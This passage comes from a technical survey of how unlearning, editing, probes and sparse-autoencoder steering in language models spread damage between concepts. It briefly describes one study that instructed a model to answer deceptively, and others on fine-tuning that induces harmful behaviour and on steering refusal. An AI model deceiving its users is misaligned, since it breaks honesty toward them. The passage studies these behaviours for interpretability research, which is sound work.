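Much worse damage can be just as reversible. After a hundred successive requests to forget, accuracy fell to 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set, but relearning brought it back to 80.0% and 65.0%. With a learning rate six times as high, both figures fell to zero, and relearning raised them only to about 2%. Both models looked ruined when judged by accuracy alone, but comparing their activations with those of the original model helped to tell such cases apart. The internal structure largely survived when the damage was reversible and changed greatly when it was not.

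A change that suppresses one answer may affect others through structure they share, even if the damage is reversible. But reversible damage isn't evidence that the model lost a feature both concepts depended on.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when unlearning makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works out the simplest case. If the target's probability falls from *p*ₜ to zero and the other answers keep their proportions, another answer's probability rises from *p*ₛ to *p*ₛ/(1 − *p*ₜ). A synonym that was the second most likely answer then becomes the most likely.

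Gradient ascent can favour the second choice even more. A model turns a score for each answer, its logit, into a probability. If the logits can move freely, a step of size *η* lowers the target's logit by *η*(1 − *p*ₜ) and raises every other answer's logit by *η* times that answer's probability, so likely answers gain the most. With three possible answers and a step size of 1, the probabilities change like this:

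| | Target | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| After two steps | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

After two steps, the third choice is less likely than it was at the start, although the researcher trained only against the target. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why running a common method of training on preferences for too long makes even the desired answers less likely.

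Li and colleagues found the effect in unlearning. They used NPO, the gentler variant of gradient ascent, to make a model forget facts about invented authors. When asked which language one of them writes in, the model originally answered "English" in a full sentence. Unlearning lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, so the usual scores counted the fact as forgotten, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

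The squeezing effect can distort a damage table by making the target look removed when the model has only changed its wording, and by raising the score of a closely related concept. If "pony" is the model's second choice wherever "horse" was its first, unlearning "horse" could raise the score for "pony" and lower the scores for less likely answers. The table would then show the least damage to the concept most strongly linked to the target.

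Li and colleagues tracked the probabilities of likely, middling and unlikely alternatives throughout training to expose the effect. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the likely alternatives more likely at first. The probabilities of these alternatives later collapsed along with the rest under gradient ascent, but stayed high under NPO. The researchers also had a language model judge whether the new answers meant the same as the old ones, which catches rewordings that counting shared words would miss.

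### Concepts that occur together

Text about horses often mentions saddles, so gradient ascent on that text directly lowers the probability of "saddle", whether or not the model represents the two concepts in overlapping ways. The damage then reflects what the forget set contains. A researcher can check for this by rewriting the passages without saddles and seeing whether the damage remains.

It is hard to know which concepts occurred together in a large model's training data. In *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024), Qiu, Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the data. They generated contracts between companies and people with random names, such as "Empblq LLC", and trained three language models on questions about them. They then used five methods to make the models unlearn one contract at a time.

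Company A had eight contracts, company B had seven and company C had one. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and method, a score that combines forgetting and retention was worse when the target was the contract between A and B than when it was the one between A and C. Much of that difference arose because the target was harder to forget when its companies appeared in many other contracts. In 11 of the 15 combinations, the models did worse on the retained contracts after forgetting the A–B contract than after forgetting the A–C contract. Connections in the data therefore seem to spread damage, but the evidence is weaker than the combined score suggests.

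Qiu and colleagues also tested whether damage spreads between contracts of the same type that have no names in common. They made the models forget either a sales contract or an employment contract, both involving company A, then asked about one sales contract and one employment contract from a separate group unconnected to A. The table shows how closely Llama 2 7B's answers matched the correct ones after gradient ascent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

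| Forgotten contract | Unconnected sales contract | Unconnected employment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.772 | 0.955 |
| Employment | 0.950 | 0.744 |

Scores for each contract type fell more when the model forgot contracts of that type. Neither a fragile test concept nor shared names can explain this. The difference of differences is (0.955 − 0.772) + (0.950 − 0.744) = 0.389, and the starting scores cancel out. But contracts of one type follow the same template, so the cause could be similar wording instead of a shared idea of a sale. The result also depends on the unlearning method. With NPO, the same calculation for the same model gives only 0.011, although the model also forgot somewhat less of the targets.

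### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a study that infers shared representation from damage:

1. Did the researchers compare the damage with that of an unrelated change of the same size, at the same place in the model?
2. Did they remove and test several unrelated concepts, and does the link survive after they subtract strength and fragility?
3. Does the model still write fluent text, and did the researchers compare removals of similar strength?
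4. If they report no damage, did they check for self-repair and for traces of the target in later layers?
5. Did they use probes or relearning to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed?
6. Did they record gains as well as losses, and look at which answers replaced the old ones?
7. Does the damage persist when the forget set no longer mentions the damaged concept, when the questions use different wording, and when another method removes the target?
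8. If they unlearned training data, did they consider what retraining without it would have changed anyway?

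## Deciding whether the damage shows a hierarchy

If a model builds "horse" from "animal" plus something specific to horses, damage should spread mostly from the general concept to the specific one. Removing "animal" should harm "horse", while removing the part specific to horses should leave "animal" intact for every other creature. But one-way damage is weak evidence by itself, because steering has produced asymmetric effects between behaviours when neither was more general than the other, and a fragile concept is damaged more than a robust one whatever the researcher removes.

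### Which vector is "horse"?

Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0, 0), the part specific to horses along (0, 1, 0) and the part specific to donkeys along (0, 0, 1). A horse input is then (1, 1, 0) and a donkey input is (1, 0, 1). A researcher trying to remove "horse" could get any of three directions, depending on what they compare the horse inputs with.

| Horses compared with | Direction removed | Horse input afterwards | Donkey input afterwards |
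|---|---|---|---|
| Many other animals | roughly (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Donkeys | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Things that aren't animals | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) |

The first number in each input is its "animal" component. Ablating (0, 1, 0) leaves the donkey's animal component at 1, as expected in a hierarchy. Ablating the whole horse direction, (1, 1, 0), cuts it to 0.5, so the damage also reaches the broader concept. Both results come from the same model, and only the comparison examples differ.

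Upward damage accumulates when a researcher removes several specific concepts. In this geometry, ablating the whole directions of *k* animals leaves 1/(*k* + 1) of the "animal" component in any other animal, so half remains after one removal and 9% after ten.

In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show pictures of a similar effect. As they erased more celebrities from Stable Diffusion, the model became visibly worse at drawing people of any kind. They reduced the problem by restricting the weight changes to directions at right angles to those that represent "person". If the model can lose the celebrities and still draw people, much of the upward damage came from the erasure method.

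Downward damage isn't guaranteed either. Ablating "animal" turns the horse input into (0, 1, 0). If a later layer reads "horse" along (0.5, 0.5, 0), its reading falls from 1 to 0.5, but if it reads along (0, 1, 0), the reading stays at 1. A model can therefore represent its concepts as a hierarchy and show no damage in either direction.

### A proposed geometry for hierarchies

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a precise version of this arrangement in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the model's final activation and a vector for that word. Park and colleagues require that adding the "animal" vector to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probability of a mammal and a bird. The vectors for "dog" and "eagle" must therefore have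 the same dot product with the "animal" vector, which means the difference between them is at right angles to it.

They prove that, if such vectors exist, "animal" is at right angles to both "bird" minus "mammal" and "mammal" minus "animal". It isn't at right angles to "mammal", because the vector for "mammal" includes the vector for "animal". The example with horses and donkeys fits this, since (1, 0, 0) is at right angles to (0, 1, −1), the difference between the two inputs.

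The researchers tested the theory by estimating a vector in Gemma 2B for each of 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They first whitened the word vectors, as in the leakage formula for ROME. Words held out from the estimate had projections close to 1 on their category's vector, and random words had projections close to 0. This pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. They also found the predicted right angles, and results for Llama 3 8B were much the same. The theory covers only the final layer and the word vectors, not what happens inside the network.

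In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) disputed the evidence from angles. They ran the original code on categories of emotions and on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. Both gave similar right angles. Even "joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Word vectors from an untrained model showed the same geometry.

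They explain this with a vocabulary of six letters in a space of six dimensions, where whitening can put all six letter vectors at right angles to one another. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are called "bleggs", and *a* is also called a "lant". Under the scaling Park and colleagues prescribe, the "blegg" vector is the average of the three letters, and its dot product with "lant" minus "blegg" is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the invented hierarchy passes the test regardless of what the model has learned. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which would give a dot product of −2.)

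Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular. But random directions in a space that size typically have cosines of only about 0.02, so most categories would look nearly perpendicular anyway. The right angles therefore give the theory little support, but the objection doesn't explain the result for held-out words, which shows that members of real categories have something in common.

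*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a position between the two. It reports that, in both simple word embeddings and large language models, the main directions of variation among word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. It derives this pattern from how often words appear near each other in text, and concludes that the hierarchy is real but doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

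### Can damage settle what angles could not?

The objection about random categories applies to damage too, even though damage depends on what later layers use. The "bleggs" are a meaningless category, but they can still produce a damage table that looks like evidence of a hierarchy. Ablating the "blegg" direction lowers the reading of each of its three letters by a third and doesn't affect the other letters. Ablating *a* doesn't change how strongly *b* and *c* read as "blegg".

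This happens because the researcher built the general direction from the same members they then tested. They can avoid it by leaving the tested member out, so that in a category of a hundred members they average the other 99. If the members are all at right angles to one another, ablating that average does no damage to the one left out. If half of each member's squared length lies in a shared component, the damage is about 50%. Damage to members left out of the estimate is therefore better evidence than the angles were.

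The scheme of Park and colleagues also predicts, more specifically, that removing a general concept should weaken the distinction between its members and everything else, but not the distinctions among the members. In the example, let the word vectors for "horse" and "donkey" equal their inputs, and give "table" the vector (0, 0, 0). A horse input scores 2 for "horse", 1 for "donkey" and 0 for "table". After the researcher ablates "animal", the scores are 1, 0 and 0. The lead of "horse" over "table" has fallen from 2 to 1, but its lead over "donkey" is still 1.

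The closest experiment replaces a general concept instead of removing it. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, estimated directions for relations such as being part of France. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany and checked whether "Germany" became more likely than "France". Across five domains, including places, people and organisms, the swaps succeeded 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

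Sakata and colleagues also changed only the direct parent and looked at the levels above it. If an edit moves Paris to Germany, the model should still place it in Europe, but if the edit moves Paris to Japan, the model should now place it in Asia. They found both results, though success varied by domain and model. Additive directions would produce this pattern. If the directions for "France" and "Germany" both contain the direction for "Europe", subtracting the first and adding the second leaves "Europe" unchanged, while replacing "France" with "Japan" also replaces "Europe" with "Asia".

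This is better evidence of a hierarchy than angles alone, but the result doesn't hold everywhere. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified an organism's parent correctly 80% of the time, yet swapping the parent worked only 12% of the time. The model either uses the organism hierarchy along other directions or hardly uses it for this task.

### KnowledgeSmith's three levels

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared interventions at different levels on a much larger scale. It tested 13 models, ranging from 1 to 123 billion parameters, on facts from biology, economics, history and physics. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write questions about each fact at a broad "root" level, an intermediate level and a specific "leaf" level. They then edited the models with AlphaEdit or applied an unlearning method called ReLearn, using between one and 10,000 training examples.

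The paper concludes that the effects of editing spread too far, while those of unlearning don't spread far enough. Its introduction says that editing over-spreads especially from higher nodes, but its results section says that it does so especially at lower levels. Because these statements conflict, the paper can't support a claim about the direction in which damage spreads.

The scoring doesn't resolve the conflict. Luo and colleagues define both kinds of spread as comparisons with the original model, but they instead measure accuracy on questions that reach the fact indirectly. They score over-spreading after an edit as 100% minus this accuracy, and under-spreading after unlearning as the accuracy itself. A model that guesses among four options would therefore score 75% for over-spreading and 25% for under-spreading, even if neither intervention had changed anything. Low accuracy after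 an edit could also mean that the new fact had spread too little, since the paper elsewhere uses the same questions to test whether updates carry over correctly.

A supplementary table covers unlearning by gradient ascent, and Luo and colleagues say that it replicates the asymmetry between levels. These are its biology results:

| Training examples | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
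| 1 | 16.67% | 16.67% | 16.67% |
| 10 | 16.67% | 16.67% | 16.67% |
| 100 | 25.00% | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| 1,000 | 29.17% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| 10,000 | 16.67% | 29.17% | 25.00% |

The first three rows show no difference between levels, and the last two rank the levels in different orders. Across all four subjects, 8 of the 20 rows are the same at every level. The average score is 19.8% for root, 21.0% for intermediate and 19.6% for leaf. Every score is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests tests of 24 questions. The averages would then differ by less than half a question, so the table does not support a hierarchy effect.

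The main unlearning results have a similar problem. For QwQ 32B, the scores in each subject are identical at all three levels, regardless of the number of training examples, from one to 1,000. Unlearning apparently had no measurable effect on this model, so its results can't show whether damage spreads. For two Mistral and two Gemma models, almost every unlearning figure matches the corresponding editing figure, which looks like a copying error.

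A second supplementary table, for an editing method called MEND, does show a difference. Accuracy was higher for leaf edits than for root edits in 19 of 20 rows, but lower for intermediate edits than for root edits in 17 of the 20. If generality had a steady effect, accuracy for intermediate edits would fall between the other two. The table also measures how well the edits worked, not what else they damaged.

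Even with better figures, the levels would be a poor model of the relation between "animal" and "horse". For the discovery of the DNA double helix, a root question is what the double helix is, and a leaf question is how it influenced research in genetics. These are broader and narrower questions about one fact, and answering the second properly requires knowing the answer to the first.

### One-way damage without a hierarchy

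That dependence between questions could also explain one-way damage in general. Answering how many chambers a horse's stomach has requires general knowledge, such as what a stomach is. Suppose removing "animal" destroys 30% of such knowledge. Up to 30% of the questions about horses that rely on it will then fail, even if the model stores its facts about horses elsewhere. Removing "horse" does no comparable harm to questions about frogs. The damage runs downward because of what the questions require, and would do so however the model arranged its concepts.

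Some of the damage to concepts below the target is also intended, as it was for labradors when the target was "dog", because a model that has truly lost "animal" can't have kept all of "horse".

Broad concepts also tend to have larger forget sets. A set of texts about animals is likely to be larger than one about horses, so unlearning it usually takes more steps and does more damage. The texts about animals probably also mention horses, which causes the same problem as mentions of saddles in texts about horses.

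### A design that would separate the explanations

A fairer experiment would start with about ten general concepts, such as "animal" and "vehicle", and several subtypes of each. The forget sets would have the same number of passages and the same total length. The "animal" set would mention none of the animals to be tested, and the "horse" set would leave out facts that hold for animals in general. Because the same number of passages covers a broad concept less thoroughly than a narrow one, the researcher would also match how completely each concept is removed.

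Some questions about horses would ask the model to choose between a horse and a donkey, and others between a horse and a table. The researcher would record the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, because accuracy might not change even when the damage has an effect. In the worked example, "horse" still scored higher than "table" after its lead was halved.

Tests of the reverse direction need a similar division. In *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026) make a classifier forget one subclass, such as Persian cats, and report accuracy separately for the other cats and for everything that should remain. An overall average could hide severe damage to the other cats because they make up so few of the classes. The paper's forgetting method would be a poor choice for this experiment, though, because it tunes the change to spare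 those related subclasses.

To check whether the questions depend on each other, the researcher would ask each one twice, once alone and once with a sentence that supplies the general knowledge, such as what a stomach is. If the reminder restores the right answer, the facts about horses were intact. A reminder might also help by reactivating the general concept, so the researcher should also try it on questions that don't need the information.

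The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the researcher should see |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Removing "animal" shrinks the gap between horse and table more than the gap between horse and donkey, and removing "horse" spares frogs |
| Dependence between questions | The damage to "horse" mostly disappears with the reminder |
| Larger forget sets | The damage becomes more even in both directions once the sets and the level of removal match |
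| Fragile subtypes | Removing "vehicle" harms "horse" about as much as removing "animal" does |

The researcher would repeat the comparison for all ten general concepts, because one pair could show the pattern by chance. If upward and downward damage were equally likely to be larger, downward damage would be larger in all ten comparisons in only about one of every 1,024 experiments. Not finding the pattern would be harder to interpret, because later layers may read "horse" only along its specific part.

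## Comparing the damage with probes and sparse autoencoders

Most researchers who study concept geometry start by training probes or a sparse autoencoder, which read the model's activations without damaging the model. Comparing the results with a damage table can help show whether a link between two concepts comes from how the model stores them, how later layers use them, or the tools the researcher chose.

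The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector *h* into a long list of numbers *f*, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results, so that *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … The directions *d*ᵢ are usually called dictionary features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. The training objective doesn't depend on whether the rest of the model uses the same directions.

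| Evidence | What it measures | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Whether a simple classifier can recover a concept from the activations | The labelled examples differ only in that concept | The model may not use the information, or the probe may detect something that accompanies the concept |
| Probe direction | The direction that best separates the examples | The model reads the concept along the same direction | The direction changes with the examples and the training method |
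| Dictionary features | Patterns that can rebuild the activations a few at a time | Each entry matches one feature of the model | One concept may be spread over many entries, or one entry may serve many concepts |
| Overlap between dictionary features | The cosine between entries, or the number of entries two concepts share | The entries match the model's own features | The overlap may come from the dictionary's training, and it leaves out the later layers |
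| Footprint | How much each tested concept changes after an intervention | The change comes from the loss or gain of the target | General damage, fragile concepts, self-repair and the choice of method all affect it |

### What an accurate probe can pick up

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still measure a mixture of concepts. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two probes that score restaurant reviews. Let *T* be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. The first probe's score is *T*, and the second's is *T* + 0.5*N*. The second score is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review, so both probes separate the two groups perfectly. But adding or removing praise for the food changes only the second score.

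Klein found the same problem in real probes. Klein trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B to score the service described in reviews, using reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Several probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. In a test with biographies, Klein compared probes that were equally accurate at distinguishing surgeons from nurses. Changing the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses.

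The examples that Klein used to train the probes caused most of this effect. Whether reviewers write "I" is almost unrelated to their opinion of a product, but probes learned to rely on it when Klein chose a sample that linked the two. With unlinked samples, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. A high cosine between the probe directions for two concepts may therefore show only that the concepts were correlated in the researcher's examples. For food and service, some overlap remained even when the examples didn't link them, perhaps because the model represents both opinions partly as praise.

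Testing a probe on examples where the two attributes conflict helps detect the problem. When Klein chose probes by this test instead of ordinary accuracy, the effect of the food opinion on the service score fell from 69% to 54% of the gap, with little loss of accuracy.

### Four concepts with known labels

A similar question for dictionaries is whether steering a feature that responds to only one concept changes only that concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences generated from grammar rules, which let them control each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, fed them to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained several kinds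 of dictionary on the activations.

They first measured how features and concepts matched up, using two scores based on how useful each feature is for predicting each concept. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of feature *i*'s usefulness that goes to concept *j*, then its disentanglement is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log *P*ᵢⱼ

with the logarithm to the base of the number of concepts. A feature that helps to predict only tense scores 1, and a feature that is equally useful for all four concepts scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to each concept and asks whether a single feature is enough to predict it.

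Disentanglement was high, meaning that most features tracked one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features, and probes usually needed about ten of them before their performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might not change its own concept much, but would rarely change the others.

To test this, the researchers took the feature most strongly correlated with each value, such as "past" or "science", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the final layer measured the change in every value. They summarised the results in two ratios. Selectivity divides the change in the target value by the total change in the values of the other three concepts, so it describes a row of a damage table. Independence divides the same change by the total change in the target value when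 they steer features for the other concepts, so it describes a column.

The table gives the average for each kind of dictionary, with the best single value in brackets. A ReLU dictionary keeps every positive activation, a Top-K dictionary keeps only the strongest few, and a shift dictionary learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. The second column shows how strongly the science domain and positive sentiment were correlated in the dictionary's training data.

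| Dictionary | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
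| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. This total covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is about half the size of the intended one. At a selectivity of 0.84, the best average in the table, it is about 15% of the intended effect. The totals also overstate the damage because they count a single shift from passive to active twice.

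Correlated training data doesn't explain the side effects, since selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons when the correlation went from 0.1 to 0.9. The features most correlated with a concept might only detect it, while other features control it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the final probe. The intended effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly. The size of the intervention is harder to rule out as a cause. Five times the highest normal activation is a large change, and some of the side effects may come from the general disturbance it creates.

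A feature can also respond to one concept and still change several, because the encoder determines when the feature is active, but steering adds the decoder's direction. In the earlier example, the model writes "horse" along (1, 0) and "donkey" along (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that reads "horse" along (1, −1.333) gives 1 for a horse and 0 for a donkey, so the feature looks disentangled. Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), however. If later layers read "donkey" along (0.8, 0.6), steering the "horse" feature by 1 raises the "donkey" reading by 0.8.

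### Why effects can add up without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the joint effect with the sum of the features' separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00 for both models and all three kinds of dictionary. The researchers call such features disjoint, meaning their effects don't interact.

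It would be easy to conclude that disjoint features belong to separate concepts. But in a linear model, the effects of any two directions add up. Steering with *αv*₁ + *βv*₂ changes a readout *r* by

*α*(*r*·*v*₁) + *β*(*r*·*v*₂)

which is exactly the sum of the two separate changes, whatever the overlaps are. In the horse and donkey example, with each animal read along its own direction, adding "horse" raises the two readings by 1 and 0.8. Adding "donkey" raises them by 0.8 and 1. Adding both raises each reading by 1.8. The effects don't interact at all, yet each direction changes both animals.

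The reverse can also happen, where a feature has no side effect by itself but interacts strongly with another. If one feature blocks a second, steering the first alone may change nothing, but it will cancel the second's effect when both are active.

An interaction test therefore shows whether the model responds roughly linearly, but provides little evidence about whether two concepts share structure. It is still useful for damage tables, because if there is no interaction, a researcher can predict the damage from intervening on both concepts by adding their rows. The near-perfect *R*² may hide small interactions, though, because the largest effects dominate *R*² and the doses ranged from 0.1 to 5 times the highest normal activation.

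### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe, a dictionary and ablation to the same concept. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. At layer 20, a probe direction *w* separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when they removed the whole direction, the model changed its answer on only 18.1% of statements.

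They then looked for the dictionary features behind this effect. They ranked the 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |*w*·*d*ᵢ|, and again by gradient, meaning how much a small change in the feature's activation would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. That is far more than expected by chance, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

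| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Removing the 16 most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 shared features, and still changed fewer answers.

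The alignment and gradient rankings both ignore how active a feature is. Ablating a feature subtracts *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, so removing a well-aligned feature does nothing if the feature is inactive. The gradient also describes only small changes. In a second comparison, ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients changed just 5.4% of answers. Ablating features chosen by combining alignment with activation changed 17.6%, although that choice made no use of the model's answers. The probe contained information about what the model used, but alignment alone wasn't enough to extract it.

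Tiwari and colleagues emphasise that features can shift the probe's reading without changing the answer. The most aligned features shifted the reading by 16% and the shared features by only 5%. But the features chosen by alignment and activation shifted the reading by 40% and also changed the most answers.

It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The gradient ranking favours features that affect the choice between these two words, so some of the shared features may just promote the word "True". Asking the model to answer "correct" or "incorrect" instead would help to distinguish these from features that represent truth.

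Removing more features didn't always do more damage, either. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. Removing the 96 features changed more answers than removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%, so their effects must extend beyond that direction. The 12.1% therefore can't be read simply as two-thirds of the direction's effect.

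Alignment with the probe direction may work better for other concepts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, several methods of choosing which features to steer ranked those closest to the probe direction near the top. A few features that were also close to it ranked low, which the paper attributes to the way dictionaries split concepts.

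### How dictionaries split, absorb and share concepts

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, even if the model uses the general category. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for splitting by checking whether a second feature made it much easier to detect a word's first letter. The second feature helped a lot for "L" but hardly at all for "N". A researcher who ablates only one of the "L" features may see little damage and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the letter.

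In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a specific feature covers. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another feature responds specifically to that name. The penalty on active entries causes this gap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains with a small model.

Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0) and the part specific to horses along (0, 1). A horse input is then (1, 1), and any other animal is (1, 0). A dictionary with these two directions as entries rebuilds a horse by activating both entries at 1. A dictionary with entries (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds a horse by activating only the second entry, at 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, a horse adds 2 with the first dictionary and 1.41 with the second,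 so training favours the second. The second dictionary's "animal" entry does not activate on horses if its encoder reads along (1, −1), which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for a horse.

This distorts both the geometry and the damage. The cosine between the "animal" and "horse" entries is 0.71, although the model's two components are at right angles. Ablating the "animal" entry has no effect on a horse input, because the entry is inactive there. Ablating the "horse" entry also removes the animal component. A damage table built from these ablations would miss the downward damage expected from a hierarchy. Projecting the direction (1, 0) out of the activations would avoid the problem, because it removes the animal component whether or not the "animal" entry is active.

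*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are measured against probe directions, so any errors in the probes affect them. A model might really store a general concept and a specific one as a single unit, in which case the absorbing dictionary would be accurate.

Dictionary entries can also serve several concepts at once. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied SAeUron, a method that erases a concept from an image generator by suppressing the concept's entries. Erasing cartoon-style dogs also damaged cartoon-style flowers. They then trained a new dictionary with a more flexible encoder and an extra training term that pulled together the encodings of pictures of the same concept and pushed apart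 those of different concepts. Erasing cartoon dogs with this dictionary left cartoon flowers largely intact.

Both cases used the same image generator, so the difference in damage came from the dictionaries and how the researchers used them. But the shared entries in the first dictionary weren't necessarily a mistake, because cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers have a style in common, and the model may well represent it once for both. A dictionary trained to keep labelled concepts apart will do so even if the model doesn't, much as LEACE and AlphaEdit can hide overlap by preventing damage. The second dictionary is therefore better for removing a concept but poor for finding out what two concepts share.

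### When closeness between features predicts damage

Narrow fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on one small task, can make it behave harmfully in other situations. At the ACL conference in 2026, Minegishi and colleagues attributed this to closeness between dictionary features, because strengthening the features needed for the task also strengthens harmful ones nearby. Their explanation appears to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the side effects of steering.

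Closeness between features could matter in fine-tuning for the same reason that a gradient step in unlearning spreads to nearby features. If training strengthens a feature along the direction *a*, and a harmful feature lies along *b* at a cosine of 0.2 to *a*, the harmful feature gains a fifth as much as the intended one.

Steering would have the same effect at that layer, since adding *a* also raises the reading along *b* by a fifth as much. The difference is where researchers measure the outcome. A feature's strength is a reading at its own layer, and cosine similarity describes such readings well. Ong and colleagues scored finished answers, after later layers had read the change along their own directions.

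The two studies also had different aims. Minegishi and colleagues tried to explain one known outcome, that harmful features grow stronger, while Ong and colleagues tried to predict the size and sign of more than 3,000 effects in each model. A weak general tendency can be enough to explain one outcome but nearly useless for predicting thousands of individual effects.

Closeness should also help more when the neighbouring features all push towards the same outcome. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered features connected with refusal and recorded the smallest dose that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours needed smaller doses, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that steering a feature with close neighbours also pushes those neighbours, which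 adds to the effect if they favour refusal too. They measured only refusal, so their result doesn't show what else the neighbours changed.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how widely the effects of steering spread by steering 300 features in each of four models and counting how many dictionary features in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 Small, features in more crowded parts of the dictionary tended to disturb more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Predictions from the dictionary's geometry alone correlated with the measured count at 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 0.09 in Pythia-70M.

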